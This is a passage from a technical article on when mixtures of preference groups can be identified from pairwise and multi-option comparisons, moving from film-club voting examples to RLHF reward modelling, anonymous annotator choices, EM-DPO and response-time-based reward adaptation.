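| Pairs and sets of three | 3 or more | All with equal groups | Chierichetti and colleagues |
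| All subsets | 3 or more | Almost all with known group sizes | Tang |
| Full rankings | 4 or more | Almost all | Zhang and colleagues |

Fewer sets are needed if they are chosen one at a time, using the votes on earlier sets. Consider two clubs. In the first, half the members score every film at 1, and the other half score A and B at 2 and the rest at 1. In the second, one half scores only A at 2, the other half scores only B at 2, and all other scores are 1. The two clubs' votes differ only on sets that contain A, B and at least one other film. A club that chose its sets of three in advance would therefore have to include every pair of films in some set, so the number of sets would grow with n². A club that chooses sets one at a time can first look for two films whose relative scores differ between the groups, then compare every other film with those two. Chierichetti and colleagues show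 that about 6n different sets are then enough.

### More groups, and options with features

More generally, K groups and n options give Kn − 1 unknowns, so the pairs provide enough equations only if n is at least 2K + 1. Three groups need at least seven options, and four need at least nine. At this minimum, there is always one more equation than there are unknowns.

These numbers may not be sufficient. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work in principle for more than two groups, but each case requires a larger computation, and they don't carry one out. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues still listed the two-group theorem as the main positive result for pooled pairs and described many other cases as open.

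More is known about full rankings. Fang and colleagues report that if everyone ranks all n options, with n at least 6, up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! groups are generically identifiable, meaning that the rankings identify almost every such population. Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. Exceptions exist as soon as there are (n + 1)/2 groups or more. With ten options, the result therefore covers up to 24 groups, with exceptions starting at six.

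If the options have known features, such as a film's length or genre, the analyst can replace the separate scores with a value function for each group. With two groups and two features, the model has only five unknowns, and votes about one film help predict votes about another. Fang and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Tkachenko and Lauw that fits such mixtures.

The two-group theorem doesn't automatically apply to such models. The scores that two features can produce have measure zero among all possible scores, so in principle they could all be exceptions to the theorem. If the features are whole numbers, such as yes-or-no indicators for genres, each score is a product of powers of a few unknowns. The equations are then polynomial again, and an analyst could use Zhang and colleagues' method to check a particular list.

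Stronger results hold when features vary continuously, as described in the previous section. Li and colleagues compare their result with two earlier theorems. A 2021 theorem required features without upper or lower limits and groups whose weights were linearly independent, which rules out having more groups than features. A 2025 theorem by Do and colleagues covers two groups and a single feature that varies over an interval. Both theorems exclude groups with opposite weights, which would also cancel out on a fixed list.

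### Votes near an exceptional case

With a finite number of votes, a population close to an exceptional case can be almost as hard to identify as the exceptional case itself.

For example, suppose that in one film club, 51% of members score films A to E at 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼, and 49% give them the same scores in reverse order. In a second club, all members have the same scores and are nearly indifferent, with each film's score 1% higher than the next one's.

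| Films compared | Two opposed groups | One nearly indifferent group |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50.33% | 50.25% |
| A and C | 50.60% | 50.50% |
| A and D | 50.78% | 50.75% |
| A and E | 50.88% | 50.99% |

The figures are the shares of votes for A. The largest gap is 0.11 percentage points, and it would take about 800,000 votes on A and E for this gap to be twice the standard error. This exact mixture of opposed groups may be another exception, but there are identifiable mixtures as close to it as we like, with nearly the same vote shares.

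Similar groups cause a different problem. If two equally large groups have nearly the same scores, their small deviations from their average cancel out, and only the squares of the deviations affect the vote shares. When the deviations are close to zero, halving the error in estimating them can take about 16 times as many votes, instead of the usual four times.

Tang's estimation theorem uses choices from the full list and from the list with one option left out. It reaches a relative error of ε at the usual rate, with a number of votes proportional to n³/ε². But the proof assumes that small errors in the vote shares cause proportionately small errors in the scores. The factor relating the two errors depends on the population and can grow without limit near an exceptional case, so the rate alone doesn't show how many votes a club would need.

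Linked votes can avoid the difficulty with opposed groups. If the club asks each member to compare A and E twice, and a member's two answers are independent given their group, then members of the opposed groups give the same answer both times with probability 0.89, compared with 0.50 for members of the nearly indifferent group. A few dozen members would be enough to tell the two clubs apart.

### How many linked votes are enough in principle

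We saw earlier that three answers per person can identify two latent classes. In *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) study a related setting where several observations are known to come from the same group. In the club example, each observation is a randomly chosen pair of films together with a member's vote.

With r groups, 2r − 1 votes per member are enough to identify the groups, as long as no two have identical vote probabilities. If the groups' vote probabilities are linearly independent, three votes per member are enough for any number of groups. By our calculation, almost every combination of up to 11 Bradley–Terry groups meets this condition with five films. Pooled votes on the same five films can't identify three groups, because they give only ten equations for 14 unknowns.

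These results again assume an unlimited number of members. They are also only about the groups' scores and sizes. Three votes may be far too few to tell which group a particular member belongs to.

### Clustering people by their net wins

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) try to recover both in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*. They consider N people in r equally large groups, each of whom compares a random selection of pairs from a list of n options. The method has three steps:

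1. For each person, count how often each option won and subtract how often it lost. The resulting list of n numbers is the person's net-win vector. Someone who prefers A to B, A to C and C to B has net wins of 2 for A, 0 for C and −2 for B.
2. Put all the net-win vectors in a table and keep only its r main directions of variation, which removes much of the remaining noise. Then group people whose vectors are close together.
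3. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the votes in each group by maximum likelihood.

Wu and colleagues randomly divide the votes into two statistically independent samples, one for the first two steps and the other for the third, to keep errors in the grouping from affecting the fit in complicated ways.

Net wins help because people rarely vote on the same pairs. With 1,200 options there are 719,400 pairs. Two people who each compare 600 pairs have half a pair in common on average, so matching their answers pair by pair is nearly useless. But each person sees each option once on average, so their net wins overlap on many options.

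Averaging over the comparisons in this way also removes noise. It projects the full record of a person's votes, which has one entry for each pair of options, onto the net-win vector, which has one entry for each option. With 1,200 options, this projection keeps only about 1/600 of the squared noise.

The projection is useful only if it preserves the differences between groups. When scores are close together, the probability of a win is nearly a linear function of the difference in log scores, and the projection keeps almost everything. Wu and colleagues prove that when the better option always wins, the projection keeps two-thirds of the squared length of the full record in long lists. For cases in between, they rely on simulations, which show a gradual change.

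Opposed groups are easy to separate by net wins, even though pooled votes can't detect them. Suppose the members of one group give five films scores of 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼, and compare all ten pairs. The films' average net wins are then 2.6, 1.4, 0, −1.4 and −2.6. For the other group, the signs are reversed. Pooling the votes adds the two groups' net wins, which gives zero for every film.

The method depends on the pairs being chosen at random. If some people compare A mainly with strong films and others compare it with weak ones, their net wins for A will differ even if they have the same preferences. Fitting the groups and their scores by EM, as in market segmentation, accounts for each opponent's strength.

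### How many comparisons the method needs

Wu and colleagues prove that their method puts most people in the right group and estimates their scores accurately if the number of comparisons per group is of the order of

r × max(n, N) × log n × (log N)².

If there are about as many people as options, each person must make a number of comparisons proportional to r², up to logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible when r is small, because even if the groups were known, any method would need a number of comparisons per group proportional to n, and at least one comparison from each person to infer that person's preferences.

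The order of growth is more informative than the guarantee. With 1,200 people, 1,200 options and two groups, the theorem's condition for accurate grouping requires about 365,000 comparisons per person, or about half of all pairs. Even then, the guarantee allows errors of up to 14% in each group. With three groups, the condition would require more comparisons per person than there are pairs.

In simulations, the method needed far fewer comparisons than the theorem requires. Wu and colleagues used 1,200 people and 1,200 options and looked for the smallest number of comparisons at which an average of fewer than 5% of people were put in the wrong group over 50 runs. Clustering by net wins needed many fewer comparisons than a standard spectral method applied to the full records. Adding the second step's noise reduction lowered the number further. K-means, a common clustering algorithm, never came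 close to finding the groups when applied to the full records in the range they tested.

In a smaller simulation, 120 people each compared about 357 pairs of options, or 5% of the possible pairs of 120 options, and the true number of groups was one, two, four or eight. The estimated scores were most accurate when the model had the correct number of groups. Slightly too many groups did little harm, but a model with too few combined people with different preferences, and a model with far too many had too few comparisons in each group. Wu and colleagues suggest increasing the number of groups one at a time and choosing the number at which the estimated scores change least from the previous step.

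These experiments used only data simulated from the model, with scores drawn at random and shared by everyone in a group. They therefore don't show how well net wins separate real groups, whose members differ. Even 357 comparisons per person is a lot. Participants in the concert hall study each made 180, with only six halls to compare.

### Later improvements

Most later progress has been on the third step, fitting a single Bradley–Terry model. Wu and colleagues' theorem limits the total error over all options, so a few scores could still be very inaccurate. Fang and colleagues review more recent theorems that limit the error in every option's score at once, which an analyst needs to rank the options reliably. When pairs are chosen at random, these theorems require comparing only a share of pairs proportional to (log n)/n, about the minimum needed to connect all the options through comparisons.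 Other results allow some options to appear much more often than others. These results generally assume that all the votes come from one population, so they don't account for people assigned to the wrong group.

For mixtures, Fang and colleagues highlight a 2023 method by Nguyen and Zhang, designed for rankings. It first clusters the data, then improves the result with EM. In each round, it updates a group's scores using a random walk between options that moves more often from losers to winners. The share of time the walk spends at each option estimates that option's score. This is faster to compute than a full maximum-likelihood fit.

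EM can stop at a poor local optimum even with a good starting point. Fang and colleagues still list efficient algorithms with proven convergence for Bradley–Terry mixtures as an open problem.

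## Anonymous forced choices in feedback for language models

Developers of language models collect comparisons much like the film club's votes, except that the options are pieces of text and nearly every pair is new. The records often don't show who made each choice, and people usually have to pick a response even when they have no preference.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives a score r(x, y) to response y to prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two responses determines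 how likely an annotator is to prefer the first. Developers fit the reward model by maximizing the probability of the recorded choices. They then train the language model to write responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and uses the choices to adjust the language model directly.

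Theoretical work often assumes a linear reward,

r(x, y) = β₁ψ₁(x, y) + … + βₙψₙ(x, y),

where each ψ is a feature of the response, such as its relevance or style, and each β is a weight. This is an additive value function whose marginal value functions are straight lines. The features don't need names, however. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, note that experiments generally take them from the last layer of a language model.

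A single reward model can misrepresent a mixed population. Suppose 30% of annotators rate response A 6 points higher than response B, and 70% rate it 1 point lower. On average, A is 1.1 points better. Yet A gets only 49% of the votes, the same as if everyone rated it 0.05 points below B, so a single reward model would learn that A is slightly worse. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), it is impossible to learn the average reward from anonymous preferences when people differ.

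### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan and colleagues ask what can be learned from anonymous choices without assuming anything about rewards. They treat each question (a prompt with two responses) separately. A person's real answer is +1 if they prefer the first response, −1 if they prefer the second, and 0 if they have no strict preference. A 0 can mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people whose real answer is 0 pick either response with equal probability when the form requires a choice.

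Imagine asking one person the same question many times. Let m be the average of that person's real answers, and a the share of them that are 0. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The average preference μ is the mean of m over people. The first response gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of forced choices.
- Persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m between people. It excludes changes of mind by the same person.
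- The share of answers that aren't strict preferences, α, is the mean of a over people.

The following populations all split fifty-fifty when they have to choose.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Same answer when asked twice | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone changes their mind at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm, opposed camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

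Uneven splits are ambiguous too. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices determine μ and leave every combination of τ and α possible that satisfies

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70% of people choose the first response, μ is 0.4. Perhaps 70% firmly prefer the first response and 30% firmly prefer the second, which gives τ = 0.84 and α = 0. It could also be that 40% firmly prefer the first and the other 60% have no preference, which gives τ = 0.24 and α = 0.6. Or each person might choose the first response 70% of the time, which gives τ = 0 and α = 0.

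These populations need different treatment. A developer might average out random errors, personalize the model for opposed camps, or ask for more information if people have no preference. If two populations have the same μ on every question, any test that uses anonymous choices to distinguish them will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of them, however many choices it uses.

It is generous to assume that people with no strict preference choose as if by a fair coin. Suppose 40% of people have no strict preference and pick the longer response 75% of the time, while the rest are evenly divided. The longer response then gets 60% of the choices, even though strict preferences are balanced. If the analyst doesn't know about this habit, the data no longer determine even μ. Randomizing the order of the responses wouldn't correct for it, though it would correct for a habit of picking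 the first response.

### What repeats and abstentions add

Suppose each person answers the same question twice, and the two answers are independent given who the person is. For someone with average answer m, the product of the two answers then averages m × m = m². The coin tosses don't change this, because they average zero and are independent. The mean product over the whole population is therefore the mean of m². Subtracting μ², which the anonymous choices reveal, leaves

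mean of m² − (mean of m)² = τ.

The product averages zero both when everyone answers at random and when nobody has a strict preference, so repeats can't separate these two cases.

If people can abstain, and do so whenever they have no strict preference, the share who abstain is α, and μ is the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second. But abstentions can't distinguish opposed camps from people who choose at random, because neither group abstains. With both repeats and abstentions, the analyst can determine all three quantities.

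Repeats are reliable only if the second answer is a fresh judgment. Suppose people who choose at random remember their first answer 40% of the time and repeat it. The product of the two answers then averages 0.4, which looks like substantial persistent disagreement. Leaving more time between the two questions would reduce this problem, but people's preferences might change in the meantime.

Persistent disagreement may also arise because annotators understood the instructions differently, not because their values differ. Similarly, α combines several reasons for not choosing. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would split α into two parts. If people can abstain both times they see a question, the analyst can also find out whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether they lean towards one response when they do choose.

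Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated answers. They used three kinds of question, each with a correct treatment.

| Correct treatment | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Average out the noise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalize | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask for more information | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The decision rule was to ask for more information if the estimate of α was above 0.15. Otherwise, the rule was to personalize if the estimate of τ was above 0.15 and to average if it wasn't. All three kinds of question had the same set of μ values, so forced choices alone couldn't distinguish them. Each question had 512 anonymous choices, plus 2 to 64 repeat pairs and the same number of answers with an option to abstain.

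The rule did little better than guessing when it had only anonymous choices. Adding repeats let it identify the questions that needed personalization, but not those that needed more information. Adding abstentions instead let it identify the questions that needed more information, but it confused the other two kinds. It identified all three kinds only when it had both repeats and abstentions.

Even the combination makes mistakes with so few repeats. By our calculation, with 64 pairs and an even split, about one in six questions that needed only averaging would appear to need personalization. The paper's guarantee is much more conservative and requires about 9,100 repeat pairs and 36,000 anonymous choices for 95% confidence on one such question. Since the simulation follows the theory's assumptions exactly, it doesn't show how well real annotators satisfy them.

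### Hidden types and choices among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues assume more about people's preferences, namely that everyone has a linear reward, that answers follow the logit formula, and that the reward's weights vary between people according to an unknown distribution. They aim to recover that distribution, which describes the hidden types, from one answer per person.

Their counterexample is the case of two equal, opposed groups from the film club, whose votes always split fifty-fifty. More generally, the share who choose the first response is

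½ + ½ × the average of tanh(t/2),

where t is the difference in reward for a given person. Reversing someone's weights reverses the sign of t and of tanh(t/2), so two people with opposite weights cancel out. Binary choices therefore show only how much more common each set of weights is than its opposite.

A third option can reveal opposed groups, as it did for the hotel guests and the film club, and the logit formula shows why. Suppose two responses have identical features, and a person's reward for the other response is t points higher. The person picks it with probability eᵗ/(eᵗ + 2). When t is small, this and the corresponding probability for a pair are approximately

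- three responses: 1/3 + 2t/9 + t²/27;
- two responses: 1/2 + t/4.

The formula for pairs contains no t² or other even power of t, so averaging it over people can reveal the average reward difference but not how much people vary around it. The formula for three responses includes every power of t.

To show that choices among three responses identify the whole distribution of weights, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem by Fox and colleagues. Besides linear rewards, logit noise and features that vary continuously over a small range around zero, it requires the following:

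- There are at least three responses, although people need only name their favourite.
- People's weights are independent of the prompts and responses they see.
- The averages of the powers of the weights don't grow too fast. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this condition.

The independence condition could fail if people write their own prompts. Programmers may ask for code and also prefer short answers, so a preference for brevity would be more common among people who ask about code.

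The paper also claims that a finite number of binary answers per person is never enough, even with infinitely many people. This is wrong. The paper's counterexample covers only one answer per person, and two answers linked to the same person are enough under the theorem's other conditions. If someone values the first response s points more than the second in one comparison and t points more in another, the product of their answers, coded as +1 and −1, averages tanh(s/2) × tanh(t/2), which is about st/4 for small differences. Averaging this over people gives the second-order information that single answers lack, and later terms in the expansion give the other even powers.

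This doesn't conflict with the market segmentation example, where two answers per person couldn't distinguish populations A and B. In that example, the questions were fixed and the groups' probabilities could take any values. Here the analyst can vary the features, and the logit formula determines how each person's probabilities change.

Chidambaram and colleagues also consider learning one person's weights from that person's binary answers alone. Under the logit formula, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first response equals the difference in reward. If the analyst knows the probability of each answer, n sufficiently different comparisons determine the weights of n features. But a single answer doesn't reveal a probability, and a language model can have thousands of features.

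### Why pooled answers can still identify groups

Earlier sections described theorems in which one binary answer per person is enough to recover the groups. These theorems don't contradict Saravanan and colleagues, who allow any combination of τ and α on one question to occur alongside any combination on another. Under that assumption, the analyst can't use answers to one question to learn what causes disagreement on another. An additive model links the questions because each person uses the same weights for all of them.

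Suppose one of two responses includes an extra example but is longer. In the first population, everyone's reward is 2 × examples − length, with length in units of 100 words, and choices follow the logit formula. In the second, half the people would accept 400 extra words for the example and half would accept only 50. In the third, everyone would accept up to 200 extra words, with no strict preference at exactly 200. The table shows how many people in each population choose the longer response.

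| Extra length | One noisy group | Two camps | No strict preference at 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 73% | 50% | 100% |
| 200 words | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 300 words | 27% | 50% | 0% |

The three populations look the same in the 200-word row. The other two rows distinguish them, but each still shows only an average preference. The argument based on jumps in the share of buyers who accept an offer works the same way.

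The conclusion depends on the additive model. Repeated questions can test the model, since a fitted model predicts τ for each question. The two camps should give τ = 1 at 200 words, so people changing their answers there would cast doubt on the model.

The 2025 counterexample needs a different explanation, because a linear reward already ties the questions together. The results differ in which weights they allow people to have. The table compares what each result assumes and what it implies about single binary answers.

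| Result | What ties questions together | Restrictions on people | What the answers identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues | Nothing | None | Average preference on each question |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Linear reward, logit noise | None that exclude opposite weights | Not the full distribution of weights |
| Li and colleagues | Linear value, logit noise | Finitely many groups with bounded weights, none zero and no two opposite | Each group's weights and share |
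| Ichimura and Thompson | Linear value, noise of any shape | One weight has the same known sign for everyone | The joint distribution of weights and noise |
| Zhang and colleagues | One score per option in each group, logit noise | Two groups, at least five options, exceptions of measure zero | Both groups' scores and shares |

The last three results also require suitable questions.

If all annotators prefer a more accurate response when everything else is equal, no two of them have exactly opposite weights. The analyst can then identify the types from binary choices, given suitable questions. The "necessity" in the 2025 paper's full title therefore means that choices among three responses are necessary only when the analyst can't rule out opposite weights. Offering three responses may still be better in practice, because the answers of nearly opposite groups almost cancel out, and separating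 the groups can require a very large number of binary answers.

A linear reward also lets us learn average weights, even when opposed groups hide the types. For two very similar responses, the share who choose the first is about ½ plus a quarter of the average difference in reward. This doesn't contradict the example of A and B, where the differences were large and nothing tied that question to others. But the method is inefficient. An average difference of 0.04 moves the share by one percentage point, and we need about 10,000 answers for that shift to be twice the standard error.

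### Training a language model for each hidden type

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, which combines expectation-maximization with DPO. It starts with one copy of the original language model for each type and alternates between E and M steps, as in market segmentation. In the E step, a copy's score for a response depends on how much more probable the response is under that copy than under the original model. The logit formula turns these scores into choice probabilities for two or more responses. The M step trains each copy by DPO instead of refitting a value function.

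The method doesn't require linear rewards, but the identifiability theorem does, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that EM-DPO will find the right types.

The experiments used simulated annotators and a model with seven billion parameters. One experiment tested the theory with three artificial personalities, who chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of them had exactly opposite weights and each made up 30% of annotators, and the third made up 40%. Each annotator made one choice, from either two or three phrases. For each personality, the table shows how often the best of the trained models ranked phrases correctly.

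| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known personalities, large data set | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The opposed personalities cancel out in binary choices, so the theory predicts that such choices reveal only the third personality. Consistent with this, EM-DPO with two phrases was only slightly better than chance for the opposed personalities and did much better for the third. Adding a third phrase raised accuracy for the opposed personalities by about 7 and 3 percentage points, but it remained far below what was possible when the personalities were known.

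This is weak evidence for the theorem itself. A choice among three phrases rejects two alternatives, so it contains more information than a binary choice even when both kinds identify the types. The phrases also scored −1, 0 or +1 on single traits, but the theorem requires features that vary continuously.

The other experiment used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people, each with 32 linked binary answers drawn from their country's results. EM-DPO gave preferred answers a larger advantage over rejected ones than a single DPO model did. But its average accuracy across the four countries was only slightly higher, at 73.5% compared with 73.0%, and the single model was more accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The evaluation also favoured EM-DPO, because for each country it used whichever of EM-DPO's trained models did best on the test data.

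A second algorithm combines the models into one for people whose type is unknown. A type's regret is the reward it loses by using the combined model instead of its own, and the algorithm is designed to minimize the largest regret across types. It reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 in the poll experiment, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment.

### Sharing features between groups

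Separate models use data inefficiently when a group is small. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a film-review experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF*, the source of the clustering step in the train study. Most people preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. As the minority shrank, the model trained by MaxMin-RLHF performed worse for it. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once it made up about 20% of the population.

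SharedRep-RLHF combines the many numbers from the language model's last layer into a few features shared by all groups. Each group's reward is a weighted average of these features. The method learns the features from everyone's comparisons and each group's weights from that group's comparisons. It assumes that the groups are known, although an analyst could first find them by clustering.

Suppose there are ten groups, and the last layer supplies 1,000 numbers. A separate linear reward for each group has 1,000 unknown weights, too many to estimate for a group with 300 comparisons. With four shared features, the group has only three free weights, because its four weights must add up to 1. The other groups' comparisons help determine the features.

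Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, with minorities of different sizes. It produced better results for the minority than MaxMin-RLHF, especially when the minority was small. It improved the win rate (how often one model's responses beat another's) by up to 20%.

The reason for the improvement isn't entirely clear. With only two groups, two shared features can represent any pair of separate rewards, since each group can put all its weight on its own feature. The best-fitting shared model would then be the same as two separate ones, and the minority would gain nothing from the majority's data. In a two-group task like the film reviews, any advantage would have to come from something else, such as the optimization process. The statistical argument is stronger when there are more groups than features.

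The shared features also have no fixed meaning, for the same reason as in the train study without value comparisons. If only one minority group cares about a feature, the other groups' answers can't help much in learning it.

### Learning a new person's weights from examples

A newcomer may also fit none of the fixed groups. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a model to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining for that person. The weights can vary continuously, so the method doesn't need groups. But the earlier choices must be linked, because they all have to come from the same kind of person.

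Sun and colleagues' theory covers a simple model with one layer of linear attention. For each example, the model multiplies the difference between the two responses' features by +1 or −1, depending on which response the person chose. It then averages the results and applies a fixed linear formula, learned in training, to estimate the person's weights. Sun and colleagues prove that this model can give wrong predictions for some people, even with unlimited examples.

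For example, suppose there is only one feature and the responses always differ by one unit. For a person with weight θ, the average is then tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. A linear formula that is correct for θ = 1 multiplies the average by 2.16, so it estimates a weight of 2.1 for the person whose weight is 4. It would predict that this person picks the better response 89% of the time, when the true figure is 98%.

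In the example, binary choices contain the necessary information, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The two people have different averages, and an ordinary logit estimate would recover both weights from enough answers. The same is true with more features, as long as the comparisons vary in every direction. The theorem therefore shows a limit of this simple model and doesn't rule out adaptation from binary choices in general.

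Sun and colleagues solve the problem by using response times as well as choices. They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. In this model, the average coded choice divided by the average response time is exactly twice the difference in reward. A linear formula can recover the weights from that ratio. Estimating the two averages requires several annotators with the same weights to answer each question.

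They also tested GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated data and on a food-choice experiment with 42 participants. Each option in the food experiment was an equal chance of getting one of two foods. The researchers treated a few participants as a new type and trained on the rest. The table shows the prediction accuracy, with 16 examples per prediction for the real participants.

| People whose choices GPT-2 predicted | Choices only | With response times |
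|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar type | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new type | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real, familiar type | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real, new type | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times helped most with new types. The simulated times came from the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the smaller gain with real participants is a better guide to how useful the method is. For real participants of a new type, the gain was about 2 percentage points with four examples and 7 with sixteen.

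The food experiment involved quick choices between familiar items. An annotator comparing two long responses spends much of the time reading, so a slow answer may reflect the length of the text more than the strength of the preference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to measure reliably and suggest looking for other signals of how strongly people prefer one response.
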